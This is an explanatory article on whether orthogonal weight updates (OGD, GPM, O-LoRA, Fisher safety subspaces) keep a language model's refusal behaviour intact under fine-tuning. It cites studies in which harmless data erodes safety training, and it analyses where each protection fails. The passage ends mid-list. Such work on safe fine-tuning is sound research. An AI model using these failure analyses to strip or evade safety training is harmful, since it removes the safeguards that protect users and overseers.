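# Does Orthogonality in Weight Space Guarantee Independence of Learned Behaviors?

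## Fine-tuning, safety directions and the senses of orthogonal

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished language model on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at one job. Most chat models are already "aligned" by then, meaning that safety training has taught them to refuse requests for help with serious harm. Fine-tuning can undo part of that training even when the new examples contain nothing harmful. In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small aligned model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 100 grade-school math problems. They then gave it 520 harmful requests and had another model grade the replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). The average grade rose from 1.24 before fine-tuning to 3.42 after.

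A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers, so a change to all of them can be pictured as an arrow in a space with billions of dimensions. In such a space, two unrelated arrows are almost always close to perpendicular. Learning arithmetic and learning to refuse seem unrelated, so we might expect the changes they produce to be nearly perpendicular, but that does not guarantee that learning arithmetic leaves refusal unchanged. Several training methods enforce perpendicularity to keep a model safe, and whether they can succeed depends on exactly what is perpendicular to what.

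Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safety training. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. After one pass over Alpaca, the share of 330 harmful instructions that drew the worst grade rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for the Llama model and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fine-tuning on Dolly did slightly less damage. Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples raised the shares to 80.0% and 91.8%. Qi and colleagues suggested that harmless data may have this effect because new training overwrites old training, or because helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict.

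### What fine-tuning changes

A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them through a stack of layers. The activations differ from one text to the next. The layers multiply them by other numbers, called weights, which stay fixed once training stops. The basic operation multiplies a list of activations x by a matrix (a grid) of weights W to produce Wx, a list in which each entry is a weighted sum of the entries of x. Between these multiplications, the model performs other operations that are not simple weighted sums, so it is hard to tell how a change in one layer will affect the final text by looking at that layer alone.

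Training reduces the loss, a number that rises as the model gets worse at predicting the answers in its examples. For each weight, the gradient gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Each training step moves all the weights a little in the direction opposite the gradient. After many steps, a layer's weights have gone from W to W + ΔW, where ΔW is that layer's weight update. Qi and colleagues write fine-tuning in this form, as a search for the update that makes the desired answers most probable. That objective does not include refusals, so the model keeps refusing only if the update happens to leave that behavior intact.

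Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a very popular alternative that uses fewer computing resources, freezes the weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is the update, ΔW = BA. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, W has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B at rank 8 have 65,536 together, or 256 times fewer. The reduction can be much larger over a whole model, and *LoRA* (2021) reported 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for GPT-3. The low rank also restricts what the update can do. A rank-8 update can respond to at most eight independent directions in its input and change its output along at most eight.

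### How the studies score safety

Measuring refusal requires a set of harmful requests and a rule for grading the replies. The most common set in this literature is AdvBench, with 520 requests. Another is HEx-PHI, which grew out of the 330 instructions of Qi and colleagues. The refusal rate is the share of requests that a model declines. The attack success rate is roughly the share it does not decline, although papers define success differently. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) counts any reply that contains no refusal phrase as a success. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to judge whether each reply is unsafe, then divides the number of unsafe replies by the number of requests.

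The third measure is a judge's harmfulness score from 1 to 5. On the scale that Wang and colleagues use, 1 is a clear refusal and 5 is explicit harmful assistance. Some papers report the average score. Qi and colleagues also report a harmfulness rate, the share of replies that score 5.

These measures can give very inconsistent results. Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on ten harmful examples using a method meant to protect refusal. On AdvBench, they report an attack success rate of 0.85%, a refusal rate of 99.15%, and the top harmfulness score for 21% of replies. A model that refuses 99% of requests should not give the most harmful kind of answer to a fifth of them, so at least one of these measures must be affected by something other than refusal.

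Judges can also mislabel meaningless answers as unsafe. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four small models on harmless tasks and tested them on 1,840 harmful prompts. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, its measured harmfulness rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. But the training had led the model to answer harmful prompts with single letters, many of which the judge marked unsafe. Safety measurements also depend on the choice of prompts. A Llama model trained on math scored as safer than the original on one benchmark and less safe on another.

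Safety results also vary by chance. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, trained five copies of the same small Llama model on the same data, changing only the random seed. At one point in training, a copy could fulfill 73% or 82% of harmful requests, depending on the seed. A gap of a few points between two methods, each run once, is therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

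The larger effects are too big to dismiss this way. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples, and attack success on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 75.4%. In a version with extra safety training beforehand, it rose from 0% to 85.7%. The training was aggressive, with five passes over the data, and the first model's score on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge, also fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, so the damage was not limited to refusals. LoRA had a much smaller effect. After the same 100 examples, attack success was 2.4% for the ordinary model and 24.5% for the one with extra safety training. With 5,000 examples, these rates rose to 44.8% and 58.8%. The problem is not confined to the smallest models. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found a substantial rise in harmfulness after one pass over Dolly in models of 8,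 14 and 32 billion weights.

Guo and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples by how closely the direction of each one's gradient matched that of the gradient from openly harmful data, then trained on the 100 that matched least. Attack success was 52.7%, compared with 76.2% for 100 random examples, so choosing the least similar examples reduced the damage but left most of it.

The damage that harmless data does to refusal varies widely. The 100 math problems that broke refusal in Qwen3-1.7B barely affected Llama-3.2-3B, whose average grade went from 1.11 to 1.38 under full fine-tuning and to 1.10 under LoRA. Wang and colleagues found comparatively modest harm from ordinary harmless data in their setting. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' study, one Qwen model became safer after math training, with harmful replies falling from 27.0% to 8.5%. When Fraser and colleagues trained a model on its own answers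 to the Dolly and Alpaca questions instead of the answers in those collections, harmfulness rose much less. This suggests that moving the weights is not enough by itself to break refusal, and that the effect depends on the direction in which the new content moves them.

### Directions, subspaces and features

The inner product of two vectors, or lists of numbers, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (1, 2) and (2, −1), it is 2 − 2 = 0. Two vectors are orthogonal, or perpendicular, when their inner product is zero. A subspace is the set of all vectors you can make by scaling and adding a few chosen vectors. In three dimensions, for example, a flat plane through the origin is a subspace. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part of the vector that lies in the subspace, much as a lamp overhead casts a stick's shadow on the floor. If the columns of a matrix U are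 perpendicular vectors of length one that span the subspace, the projection is P = UUᵀ, where Uᵀ is U with its rows and columns swapped. Multiplying a vector by P keeps the part inside the subspace, and multiplying it by I − P keeps the rest, where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged.

The singular value decomposition breaks any matrix into simple pieces, strongest first. Applied to a weight update, it gives

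ΔW x = σ₁(v₁·x)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·x)u₂ + …

Singular value decomposition splits a weight matrix into pieces. Each piece takes the component of the input x along one input direction v, scales it by a strength σ, and writes it along one output direction u. Researchers usually use this decomposition to look for a safety subspace, a small set of directions that might hold a model's safe behavior. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtract a model's weights before alignment from its weights afterward, decompose the difference, and take the few strongest output directions as the candidate subspace. They can then keep only the part of any later update that lies inside this subspace, or only the part outside it.

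The same language applies to activations. A feature is a property of the input that a model represents, such as "this text is in French" or "this request is dangerous", and researchers usually model it as a direction in activation space. A model can represent more features than it has dimensions by storing them in superposition, with directions that overlap. Similarly, a car with only two dials could show fuel level, engine temperature and oil pressure if low oil pressure moved both needles slightly. The driver would usually read the dials correctly, because low oil pressure, low fuel and an overheating engine rarely coincide, but occasionally one warning would look like another. This kind of error is called interference, and researchers have used toy models to study it under controlled conditions.

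### Four meanings of "orthogonal"

Papers on safe fine-tuning use "orthogonal" for at least four different conditions. Three of them concern weight updates, and a layer with two inputs and two outputs is enough to show how these three differ.

Whole-update orthogonality means that two updates, each flattened into one long vector, have an inner product of zero. Suppose safety training added S, which flattens row by row to (1, 0, 0, 1), and math training then added T, which flattens to (1, 0, 0, −1). The inner product is 1 − 1 = 0, so the updates are orthogonal. But for the activation (0, 1), S contributes (0, 1) to the output and T contributes (0, −1), so T cancels the safety update on that input. The inner product is still zero because the two updates agree on the activation (1, 0), which offsets their opposition on (0, 1).

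Input-side orthogonality requires ΔW x = 0 for every x in a protected set of inputs, such as the activations that harmful requests produce at a layer. In other words, every protected input lies in the null space of ΔW. In the small example, protecting (0, 1) would force the second column of T to be zero, which rules out the cancellation. Replacing the update with ΔW(I − P) enforces the condition, where P projects onto the subspace that the protected inputs span. The update can still write along any output direction in response to other inputs.

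Output-side orthogonality requires the update to add nothing to the layer's output along the protected directions, whatever the input. Here the projection goes on the left, as (I − P)ΔW, which is the version Ponkshe and colleagues test. Such an update can still change how the layer responds to a harmful request, as long as the change has no component along a protected direction.

The order of multiplication matters because the two conditions protect different things, and neither implies the other. Both are stronger than whole-update orthogonality if the protected set is large enough. In the decomposition above, the inner product of S and T is a sum of terms σ(u·Tv), one for each piece of S. All the terms are zero if T gives zero on every input direction v that S responds to, or if T writes nothing along any output direction u that S uses. The example shows that the converse fails, because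 the sum can be zero even when none of its terms is.

The remaining sense of orthogonal applies to directions in activation space rather than to weight updates. For example, the direction for a harmless feature can be perpendicular to a refusal direction, which reduces refusal when removed and induces it when added. Asif and Amiri split the change that training makes to a model's activations into a part inside a refusal subspace and a part perpendicular to it. They measure interference as the length of the inside part divided by the length of the whole change. They also note, from earlier experiments on refusal directions, that orthogonality alone does not make two directions independent under intervention.

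All four conditions describe angles. Behavioral independence means that training or removing one behavior leaves another unchanged in the model's outputs. For refusal, the refusal rate and harmfulness scores would be the same before and after the math training, within the noise that Fraser and colleagues measured. Dozens of layers separate the angles from the outputs, and changes in earlier layers may already have shifted the activations that each layer receives. It is still unknown whether any of the four conditions implies behavioral independence and, if one does, for which inputs and for how much training.

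## What orthogonal updates guarantee in theory

Take one number that a language model produces, such as the score it gives to "Sorry" as the first word of its reply to a prompt x. Write this score as f(x; θ), where θ stands for all the model's weights. If further training changes the weights by a small amount δ, the new score is approximately

f(x; θ + δ) ≈ f(x; θ) + ∇f(x; θ)·δ

Here ∇f(x; θ) is the gradient of the score instead of the loss, and the last term is its inner product with the weight change δ. The first-order guarantee is that if δ is orthogonal to this gradient, the term is zero and the score stays the same, apart from an error that shrinks faster than the step.

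The guarantee covers one score on one prompt. A model that chooses among 100,000 words has 100,000 scores per prompt, each with its own gradient, and these gradients differ from prompt to prompt. The guarantee also holds only for small steps. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection*, Singh, Dhaulakhandi and colleagues (2026) report that if a step is orthogonal to the gradient of an old task's loss and its length is proportional to the learning rate η, that loss changes by an amount of order η². Halving the learning rate therefore cuts the error of a single step to about a quarter.

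Many small steps orthogonal to the output's initial gradient can add up to a large change in the output. For example, a network with two weights that multiplies its input by θ₁ and then by θ₂ turns an input of 1 into θ₁θ₂. At θ = (1, 1), the output is 1 and its gradient is (1, 1), so the direction (1, −1) is orthogonal to the gradient. Moving each weight by 0.01 in that direction gives 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999, an error of 0.0001. Moving each by 0.1 gives 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, an error 100 times larger. Moving each by 1 gives 2 × 0 = 0.

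Taking smaller steps doesn't help if every step uses the gradient from the starting point, because the steps all point the same way and end in the same place. Recomputing the gradient after each step would help, since the path could then bend to follow the curve θ₁θ₂ = 1. But recomputing it requires the old inputs, which the person doing the new training may not have. (Curvature can also bend training itself toward the protected directions, which is a separate problem.)

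### Orthogonal Gradient Descent

Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues (2019) turned the first-order guarantee into a training method in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*. Continual learning means teaching a network several tasks in sequence, without access to the earlier tasks' data. With ordinary training, the network tends to lose earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning a safety-trained chat model is also continual learning, with refusal as one of the earlier tasks.

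Orthogonal Gradient Descent (OGD) starts once the network has learned its first task. The network here is a classifier, which scores each possible class and picks the one with the highest score. For each example in a sample of the training data, OGD stores the gradient of the correct class's score. Farajtabar and colleagues found that this worked slightly better than storing a gradient for every class, which would also multiply the memory needed.

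They store gradients of the scores because gradients of the loss can vanish. The loss gradient for an example is the sum of the gradients of its scores, each weighted by the network's error on that score (the predicted probability minus the correct value). When the network is nearly certain of the correct answer, these errors are close to zero, and so is the loss gradient. A change to the weights could still make that answer wrong, and the gradients of the scores show which changes would do so.

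The stored gradients usually overlap, so OGD first makes them perpendicular to one another with the Gram-Schmidt procedure. It keeps the first gradient as it is, then subtracts from each later one its projections onto those already processed. If the first two gradients are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0), the second becomes (0, 1, 0). During training on the new task, OGD computes the ordinary loss gradient g and removes its projection onto every stored vector vᵢ:

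g̃ = g − Σ [(g·vᵢ)/(vᵢ·vᵢ)] vᵢ

With g = (3, 2, 5), the result is (0, 0, 5). Without Gram-Schmidt, the same formula would remove the shared part twice and give (−2.5, −0.5, 5), which isn't orthogonal to either original gradient.

The weights then move a small step in the direction −g̃. The inner product of −g̃ and g is −‖g̃‖², where ‖g̃‖ is the length of g̃. This is negative unless the projection has removed all of g, so a small enough step still reduces the new task's loss. When the new task is finished, OGD adds a sample of that task's gradients to the store.

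Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, using a small network with about 90,000 weights and 200 stored gradients per task. They ran three tests of five tasks each. In the first, they shuffled the pixels in a different fixed way for each task. In the second, they rotated the digits by 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 degrees, depending on the task. In the third, they gave each task two of the ten digits and its own output layer. The table shows accuracy on the first task after the network had trained on all five. A-GEM is a competing method that keeps old examples and uses their loss gradients.

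| Training method | Shuffled pixels | Rotated digits | Two digits per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 60.6% | 62.9% | 88.2% |
| OGD | 79.5% | 75.6% | 98.6% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 72.6% | 92.9% |
| All tasks together | 93.2% | 92.1% | 99.6% |

OGD recovered much of what ordinary training lost, but on the first two tests it remained 14 to 17 points below training on all the tasks together. OGD did worse with larger learning rates, as expected from the first-order argument. All the methods failed badly when the tasks were very different, such as when the second task's digits were rotated by more than 90 degrees.

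Memory is a serious obstacle to using OGD on language models. Each stored gradient contains one number per weight, so 200 gradients for a model with 8 billion weights would contain 1.6 trillion numbers, or about 3.2 terabytes at two bytes each. OGD also stores more gradients with each new task.

Singh and colleagues reduced memory use by 90% with a more selective rule. At each layer, their method compares the new gradient with a random sample of stored ones and finds the closest match. It accepts the step unchanged if the match is good, projects it if the match is moderate, and discards it if the match is poor. The guarantee doesn't hold for steps accepted unchanged, because a step that closely matches one stored gradient can still point against another.

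On a version of the two-digit test, OGD protected the first task almost perfectly, but this made it worse at the later ones. It scored 99.9% on the first task and only 42.7% on the last, while the selective method scored 93.6% and 86.8%. Averaged over the five tasks, the selective method scored about 80%, OGD 68% and ordinary training 76%. An older method, which penalizes changes to important weights and uses no projection, averaged 97%.

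### When the guarantee is exact

*Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* (Abbana Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama, 2020) proves that, under idealized conditions, OGD forgets nothing about its stored examples. The proof applies in the neural tangent kernel regime, which describes extremely wide networks. As a network gets wider, each weight needs to move less to fit the data, and in the limit of infinite width the gradients ∇f(x) stay constant throughout training. The approximation at the start of this section then becomes an equality, however far the weights move. The neural tangent kernel is the inner product ∇f(x)·∇f(x′), which measures how much training on x′ changes the output on x.

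The proof is short. Let θ_k be the weights after task k, and let x be an example from that task whose gradient is in the store. Because the gradient is constant, the total change in the output on x by the end of a later task m is

∇f(x)·(θ_{k+1} − θ_k) + ∇f(x)·(θ_{k+2} − θ_{k+1}) + … + ∇f(x)·(θ_m − θ_{m−1})

Each difference in brackets is a sum of training steps, and OGD made every step orthogonal to ∇f(x). So every term is zero, and the output on x is exactly what it was after task k, regardless of the number of later tasks.

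The result covers only stored examples. For any other input z, the change is ∇f(z)·(θ_m − θ_k), which is guaranteed to be zero only if ∇f(z) is a linear combination of stored gradients. Abbana Bennani and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the average loss on new examples from old tasks, assuming the store has room for every training example. Unlike the limit for ordinary training, the limit for OGD has no term for forgetting, but a limit on average loss still allows individual answers to change.

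Real networks have finite width, and their gradients change as they learn, so a gradient stored after the first task may be inaccurate by the tenth. To measure the effect of this, Abbana Bennani and colleagues built a variant of OGD called OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their gradients at the end of every task. They measured forgetting as the drop from a network's best accuracy on a task to its final accuracy, averaged over the earlier tasks.

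OGD+ reduced forgetting from 17.8 points to 8.6 on 15 rotated-digit tasks, and from 9.7 to 6.0 on 15 shuffled-pixel tasks. *ONG* (Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati, 2025) later found similar gains on both tests. Stale gradients therefore seem to explain much of OGD's forgetting on these tests, although OGD+ also protects more directions because it adds the fresh gradients to the old ones.

The digit networks had only about two weights per training example. In two image tests with 28 and 1,166 weights per example, OGD+ made almost no difference. Abbana Bennani and colleagues attribute this to gradients that barely change in such networks, which fits the theory. But forgetting was still about 21 and 13 points in those tests. If stale gradients weren't the cause, the limited store probably was, because it leaves most inputs unprotected. A language model has billions of weights, and its gradients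 may stay closer to constant during a short fine-tuning run, but most inputs would still be unprotected.

The choice of optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into steps, can also break the guarantee. Yadav and colleagues combined OGD with natural gradients, which rescale the gradient according to how sensitive the model's predictions are to weight changes in each direction. Forgetting on the shuffled-pixel test rose from 4.2 points to 58.7.

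The first-order formula suggests that this happens because their method makes the gradients orthogonal after rescaling them, so a step can still overlap with the real gradients. Suppose an output has the gradient (1, 1), which rescaling turns into (1, 0.25). The step (0.25, −1) is orthogonal to the rescaled vector, but its inner product with the real gradient is −0.75, so the output changes. The method also learned the newest task better than plain OGD (96.4% against 93.4%), so it may have moved the weights further as well.

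The same issue affects Adam, the most common optimizer for fine-tuning language models. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately, so projecting the gradient beforehand doesn't ensure that the final step is orthogonal. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, adds a further change that isn't projected. An implementation has to project the whole step after these adjustments. Farajtabar and colleagues used plain gradient descent and left Adam to future work.

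### Protecting a layer's inputs

The input-side condition from the previous section, ΔW x = 0, gives a stronger guarantee and uses less memory. *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (Saha, Garg and Roy, 2021) bases a method on it. When a layer multiplies its input x by the matrix W, the gradient of the loss with respect to W is e xᵀ, where e is an error signal from the later layers. Every row of e xᵀ is a multiple of x, so ordinary training on a task changes each row of W only within the span of the task's inputs. Changes orthogonal to that span don't affect the layer's output for those inputs.

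After each task, Gradient Projection Memory (GPM) runs a sample of training examples through the network and records the inputs to each layer. It places each layer's inputs side by side in a matrix and finds their strongest directions by singular value decomposition. It keeps just enough directions to account for a chosen share, such as 95% or 99%, of the inputs' total squared size. GPM then multiplies each later gradient on the right by I − P, where P is the projection onto the space spanned by the stored directions. After the next task, it adds any strong directions it hasn't already stored.

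If GPM kept every direction, the guarantee would be exact for steps of any size. Consider a stored example and follow it through the network one layer at a time:

1. The first layer receives the same input x₁ as before. Since ΔW₁x₁ = 0, it computes (W₁ + ΔW₁)x₁ = W₁x₁, the same output as before.
2. The fixed operations between the layers turn the same numbers into the same numbers, so the second layer also receives its old input x₂. That input is in the protected set for the second layer, so ΔW₂x₂ = 0 and the second layer's output is unchanged too.
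3. The argument repeats at every layer, so the network's final output is exactly what it was.

This guarantee doesn't depend on a linear approximation, so it holds however far the weights move. But the condition must hold for every part of the network that training changes. Changing a bias, a number that a layer adds to its output whatever the input, would also shift the outputs for protected inputs. Saha and colleagues used networks without biases and froze the parameters of the normalization layers after the first task.

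For a language model, the protected set must also include the activations at every word position, including those in the reply. If it includes only the activations from a harmful prompt, the argument guarantees only that the scores for the first word of the reply stay the same. Once the model has written that word, it processes a new position, whose activations may lie outside the protected set. The reply could then begin with a refusal and go on to comply.

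The input-side condition implies the condition behind OGD. At a given layer, the gradient of any output has the form b xᵀ, where b depends on the later layers. Its inner product with ΔW is b·(ΔW x), which is zero for every b if ΔW x = 0. GPM therefore protects an input regardless of what the later layers compute, but it restricts updates more. In a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, one protected input direction rules out 4,096 of the 16.8 million independent directions in which the weights can change, while one stored gradient in OGD rules out a single direction in the space of all the model's weights.

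GPM needs much less memory than OGD, because a protected direction is only as long as the layer's input. On ten shuffled-pixel tasks, Saha and colleagues found that GPM used about 400 times less memory and had an average accuracy of 93.9%, compared with 82.6% for OGD. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by an average of 3 points with GPM and 14 with OGD. On two harder tests with photographs, GPM's average forgetting rounded to zero, although its accuracy was 7 and 9 points below that of a network trained on all the tasks together. Each task in those two tests had its own output layer, which later tasks never changed, whereas all of a language model's behaviors share one output layer.

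The threshold makes the guarantee approximate. If GPM keeps 95% of the squared size of the inputs, later training can still change the weights along the directions that hold the other 5%. Saha and colleagues measured ΔW x on old examples and found that both it and forgetting shrank as they raised the threshold. But a higher threshold leaves fewer directions for new learning. After five unrelated image tasks, GPM had closed off 78% of the space, and once the whole space is closed off, the network can learn nothing more.

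A language model's activations could quickly span a layer's entire input space. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, any 4,096 linearly independent activations do so, and the only update that gives zero on all of them is ΔW = 0. A few hundred prompts of ordinary length contain more word positions than that. In practice, any useful method has to discard weaker directions, which is risky because, under superposition, features outnumber dimensions and the discarded directions may matter.

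New learning can also be impossible simply because no set of weights is optimal for all the tasks. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (Peng, Giampouras and Vidal, 2023) studies a hypothetical learner that, at each new task, considers only the weights that are already optimal for every earlier task, and proves that this learner never forgets if some set of weights is optimal for all the tasks. For linear regression, OGD finds the same solutions as this learner. GPM approximates the same projection and applies it to each layer of a deep network.

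When the old and new tasks have no common solution, these methods can fail to learn the new task. Suppose the old task requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 1 and the new one requires θ₁ + θ₂ = 2. Projection removes all movement along (1, 1), the only direction that would help, so training makes no progress. Fine-tuning a model to answer requests it should refuse creates this kind of conflict. Fine-tuning it on math problems presumably doesn't, since a model can solve equations and still refuse to help with a crime.

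### Why new inputs can still change

The layer-by-layer argument covers only the stored examples, but a safety method has to work on harmful requests that nobody stored. For a new input x, the activation at a given layer can have a part inside the protected space and a part outside it. The update ΔW maps the inside part to zero, so only the outside part changes the layer's output. That change can be as large as the length of the outside part multiplied by the largest factor by which ΔW stretches any vector.

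Even when only a small part of an activation lies outside the protected subspace, the update can change the output substantially, because the orthogonality condition doesn't limit the size of ΔW. Suppose the protected input is (1, 0) and the update has rows (0, 0) and (0, 5). A new request produces the activation (0.98, 0.2), which points in almost the same direction as the protected input. The update still changes the output by (0, 1), which is about as long as the activation. Later layers then receive activations that differ from those the original model would have produced.

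An input can lie entirely inside the first layer's protected space and still end up outside the second layer's. Suppose the stored input is (1, −1), and the first layer passes it unchanged to an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. The second layer receives (1, 0), so its protected space consists of the multiples of (1, 0). The input (−1, 1) is −1 times the stored input, so the first layer's update has no effect on it. But the operation turns it into (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the second layer's protected space, so the second layer's update can change the output by any amount.

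So protection carries over to new requests only if their activations stay close to the protected space at every layer and the update isn't large in the remaining directions. These conditions may hold for a new harmful request worded much like the stored ones, but that is less certain for a request in another language or one hidden inside a story. GuardSpace and several other methods for protecting refusal rely on this transfer, and only experiments can show how well it works.

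### Updates that are orthogonal to other updates

OGD compares a new update with the gradients of old outputs, and GPM compares it with old inputs. Some methods compare it only with the old weight update, which takes less work but is a weaker condition, even in the constant-gradient regime. In that regime, the old update is a weighted sum of gradients from the old task's training examples. A new update that is orthogonal to each of those gradients is also orthogonal to their sum, but one that is orthogonal only to the sum can still change the output on every example.

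Two small matrices show how this can go wrong. Suppose safety training adds S = r aᵀ to a layer, where a is the activation that a harmful request produces and r is the direction that safety training writes in response. New training then adds N = r′ aᵀ, where r′ is perpendicular to r. With a = (1, 2), r = (1, 0) and r′ = (0, 1), and a semicolon between rows, the updates are

S = [1 2; 0 0] and N = [0 0; 1 2]

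Flattened, S and N are (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2), so their inner product is zero. But both produce nonzero outputs on the harmful request. Sa = (5, 0), and Na = (0, 5), which is r′ multiplied by the squared length of a. If the layer's other weights contribute nothing, adding N changes its output on the request from (5, 0) to (5, 5).

Whether this affects refusal depends on the later layers. Suppose the next layer computes a refusal score by subtracting the second number from the first, and the model refuses when the score is positive. The score then falls from 5 to 0, and the model stops refusing. If the next layer instead reads only the first number, the change doesn't affect refusal.

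In this example, N is orthogonal to S as a whole, and its output has no component along r, so it also meets the output-side condition. OGD would have blocked N because the gradient of the refusal score with respect to this layer, [1 2; −1 −2], is not orthogonal to N. Their inner product is −5, which is exactly the change in the score. GPM would also have blocked N, because Na is not zero.

The example works only if the later layers have changed since the safety update, or if they respond to something that the safety update didn't use. If the next layer had always subtracted the second number from the first, gradient descent on this layer alone would have changed its output along (1, −1), and an update orthogonal to that direction would not have affected the score. Both conditions are common in deep networks. For instance, most language models rescale their activations to a standard length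 between layers. If that length is 1, (5, 0) becomes (1, 0), while (5, 5) becomes roughly (0.71, 0.71), so even a layer that uses only the first number would receive a weaker signal.

O-LoRA enforces the output-side condition. In *Orthogonal Subspace Learning for Language Model Continual Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained a separate LoRA adapter for each task and froze the earlier ones. Recall that a LoRA update is ΔW = BA, so A picks out directions in the layer's input and the columns of B are the directions it writes. For each earlier task i, O-LoRA adds a penalty on the new task t equal to the sum of the squared entries of BᵢᵀBₜ. (The original paper swaps the letters A and B. A 2025 follow-up, *Orthogonal Low-rank Adaptation in Lie Groups for Continual Learning*, writes the constraint as it appears here.)

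If the penalty reaches zero, the new adapter writes only in directions perpendicular to those of the earlier adapters, so its full update is also orthogonal to theirs. But nothing constrains A, so the new adapter can still respond to the old task's inputs, as N does in the example above. The penalty is also soft, so training can leave some overlap if that helps with the new task.

Wang, Chen and colleagues justify the method with the hypothesis that an adapter captures the main gradient directions of its task. This has some support, because the gradient for B is computed from error signals from later layers, so the columns of B tend to lie along directions in which the old task's loss was sensitive. To first order, an update that avoids those directions should do less damage to the old task. But an adapter of rank 8 captures at most eight directions per layer, and they reflect the sensitivities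 during the old task's training, when the later layers may have been different.

The penalty helped in the paper's experiments, which trained T5-large, an older language model, on four text-classification tasks in a row. Average accuracy at the end was 75.8% with O-LoRA and 66.4% with separate adapters and no penalty, compared with 80.0% for training on all the tasks together. Over 15 tasks, the figures were 69.6%, 61.2% and 76.5%, in the same order. The comparison with unpenalized adapters is more informative because it separates the effect of orthogonality from that of freezing the old adapters.

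Another of their tests is closer to the safety problem because it measured a general ability that the new training didn't target. They took a LLaMA-7B model already instruction-tuned on Alpaca and trained it on the same four classification tasks. Before this training, the model scored 37.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Its score fell to 28.6% with separate adapters and no orthogonality penalty, but only to 33.6% with O-LoRA, so orthogonality prevented a little over half of the loss.

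## How curvature can bend training toward safety directions

Training can start out orthogonal to every direction that safety depends on and still damage safety later, because the gradient changes direction as the weights move. Springer and colleagues, who broke the Qwen model's refusals with 100 math problems, used this fact as the basis for a theory of safety failure in February 2026. They conclude that orthogonality gives false reassurance. Their mathematics has some gaps but supports this conclusion for ordinary fine-tuning. It is much less relevant to methods that project every update to keep it orthogonal to the safety directions.

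### Why a random update would be harmless

Springer and colleagues first calculate the effect of a random fine-tuning update. Suppose safety depends on d directions in a space of n weights. On average, a random update spreads its squared length evenly over n perpendicular directions, so the d-dimensional safety subspace gets d/n of it. With 1.7 billion weights and 1,000 safety directions, that share is about 0.6 millionths, and the part of the update inside the subspace is less than a thousandth as long as the whole update.

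If real updates behaved like this, fine-tuning would almost never hurt safety. But 100 harmless examples can break refusal, and the damage varies widely from task to task. Springer and colleagues give two reasons why the random model fails. Real updates have structure, since they come from the gradients of particular examples, and the sensitive directions can change during training. (They also cite pruning experiments in which a few weights matter far more than the rest, but the random model assumes a small sensitive set too.)

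### The Fisher information matrix

To find the sensitive directions, Springer and colleagues use the Fisher information matrix, F. For a prompt and a reply, let s be the gradient of the log of the probability that the model gives that reply. F is the average of s sᵀ over a set of prompts, with replies drawn from the model itself. Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-DRIFT*, derive what F measures. If the weights change by a small amount δ, the model's replies to those prompts shift by about

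½ δᵀFδ

Here the shift is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions match and grows as they differ more. The formula has no term proportional to δ because the divergence is at its minimum when δ = 0. The formula's error is on the order of the cube of δ's length.

Suppose a single weight θ sets the probability p that the model refuses, through a logistic curve. The Fisher information F is then p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when the model refuses half the time and about 0.01 when it refuses 99% of the time. With many weights, F is a matrix with perpendicular eigenvectors, and the penalty for moving a distance a along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ is ½λa². Springer and colleagues define the safety subspace as the span of the d eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

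Jung and colleagues use a standard inequality to show that if the average divergence is D, the average probability of any chosen set of bad replies can rise by at most √(D/2). An average divergence of 0.005 allows a rise of up to 5 percentage points, and 0.08 allows up to 20.

### The Alignment Instability Condition

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the starting weights, P the projection onto the safety subspace, and H the Hessian, the matrix that describes how the gradient changes as the weights move. If the weights move by −tg for small t, the gradient changes by about −tHg. Even when g has no component in the safety subspace (Pg = 0), Hg can have one (PHg ≠ 0).

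Springer and colleagues call their three assumptions the Alignment Instability Condition:

1. Safety is sensitive in only a few directions. The d largest eigenvalues of F are all at least λ, and the rest add up to no more than a small number ε.
2. The initial gradient almost misses those directions, so ‖Pg‖ ≤ ε.
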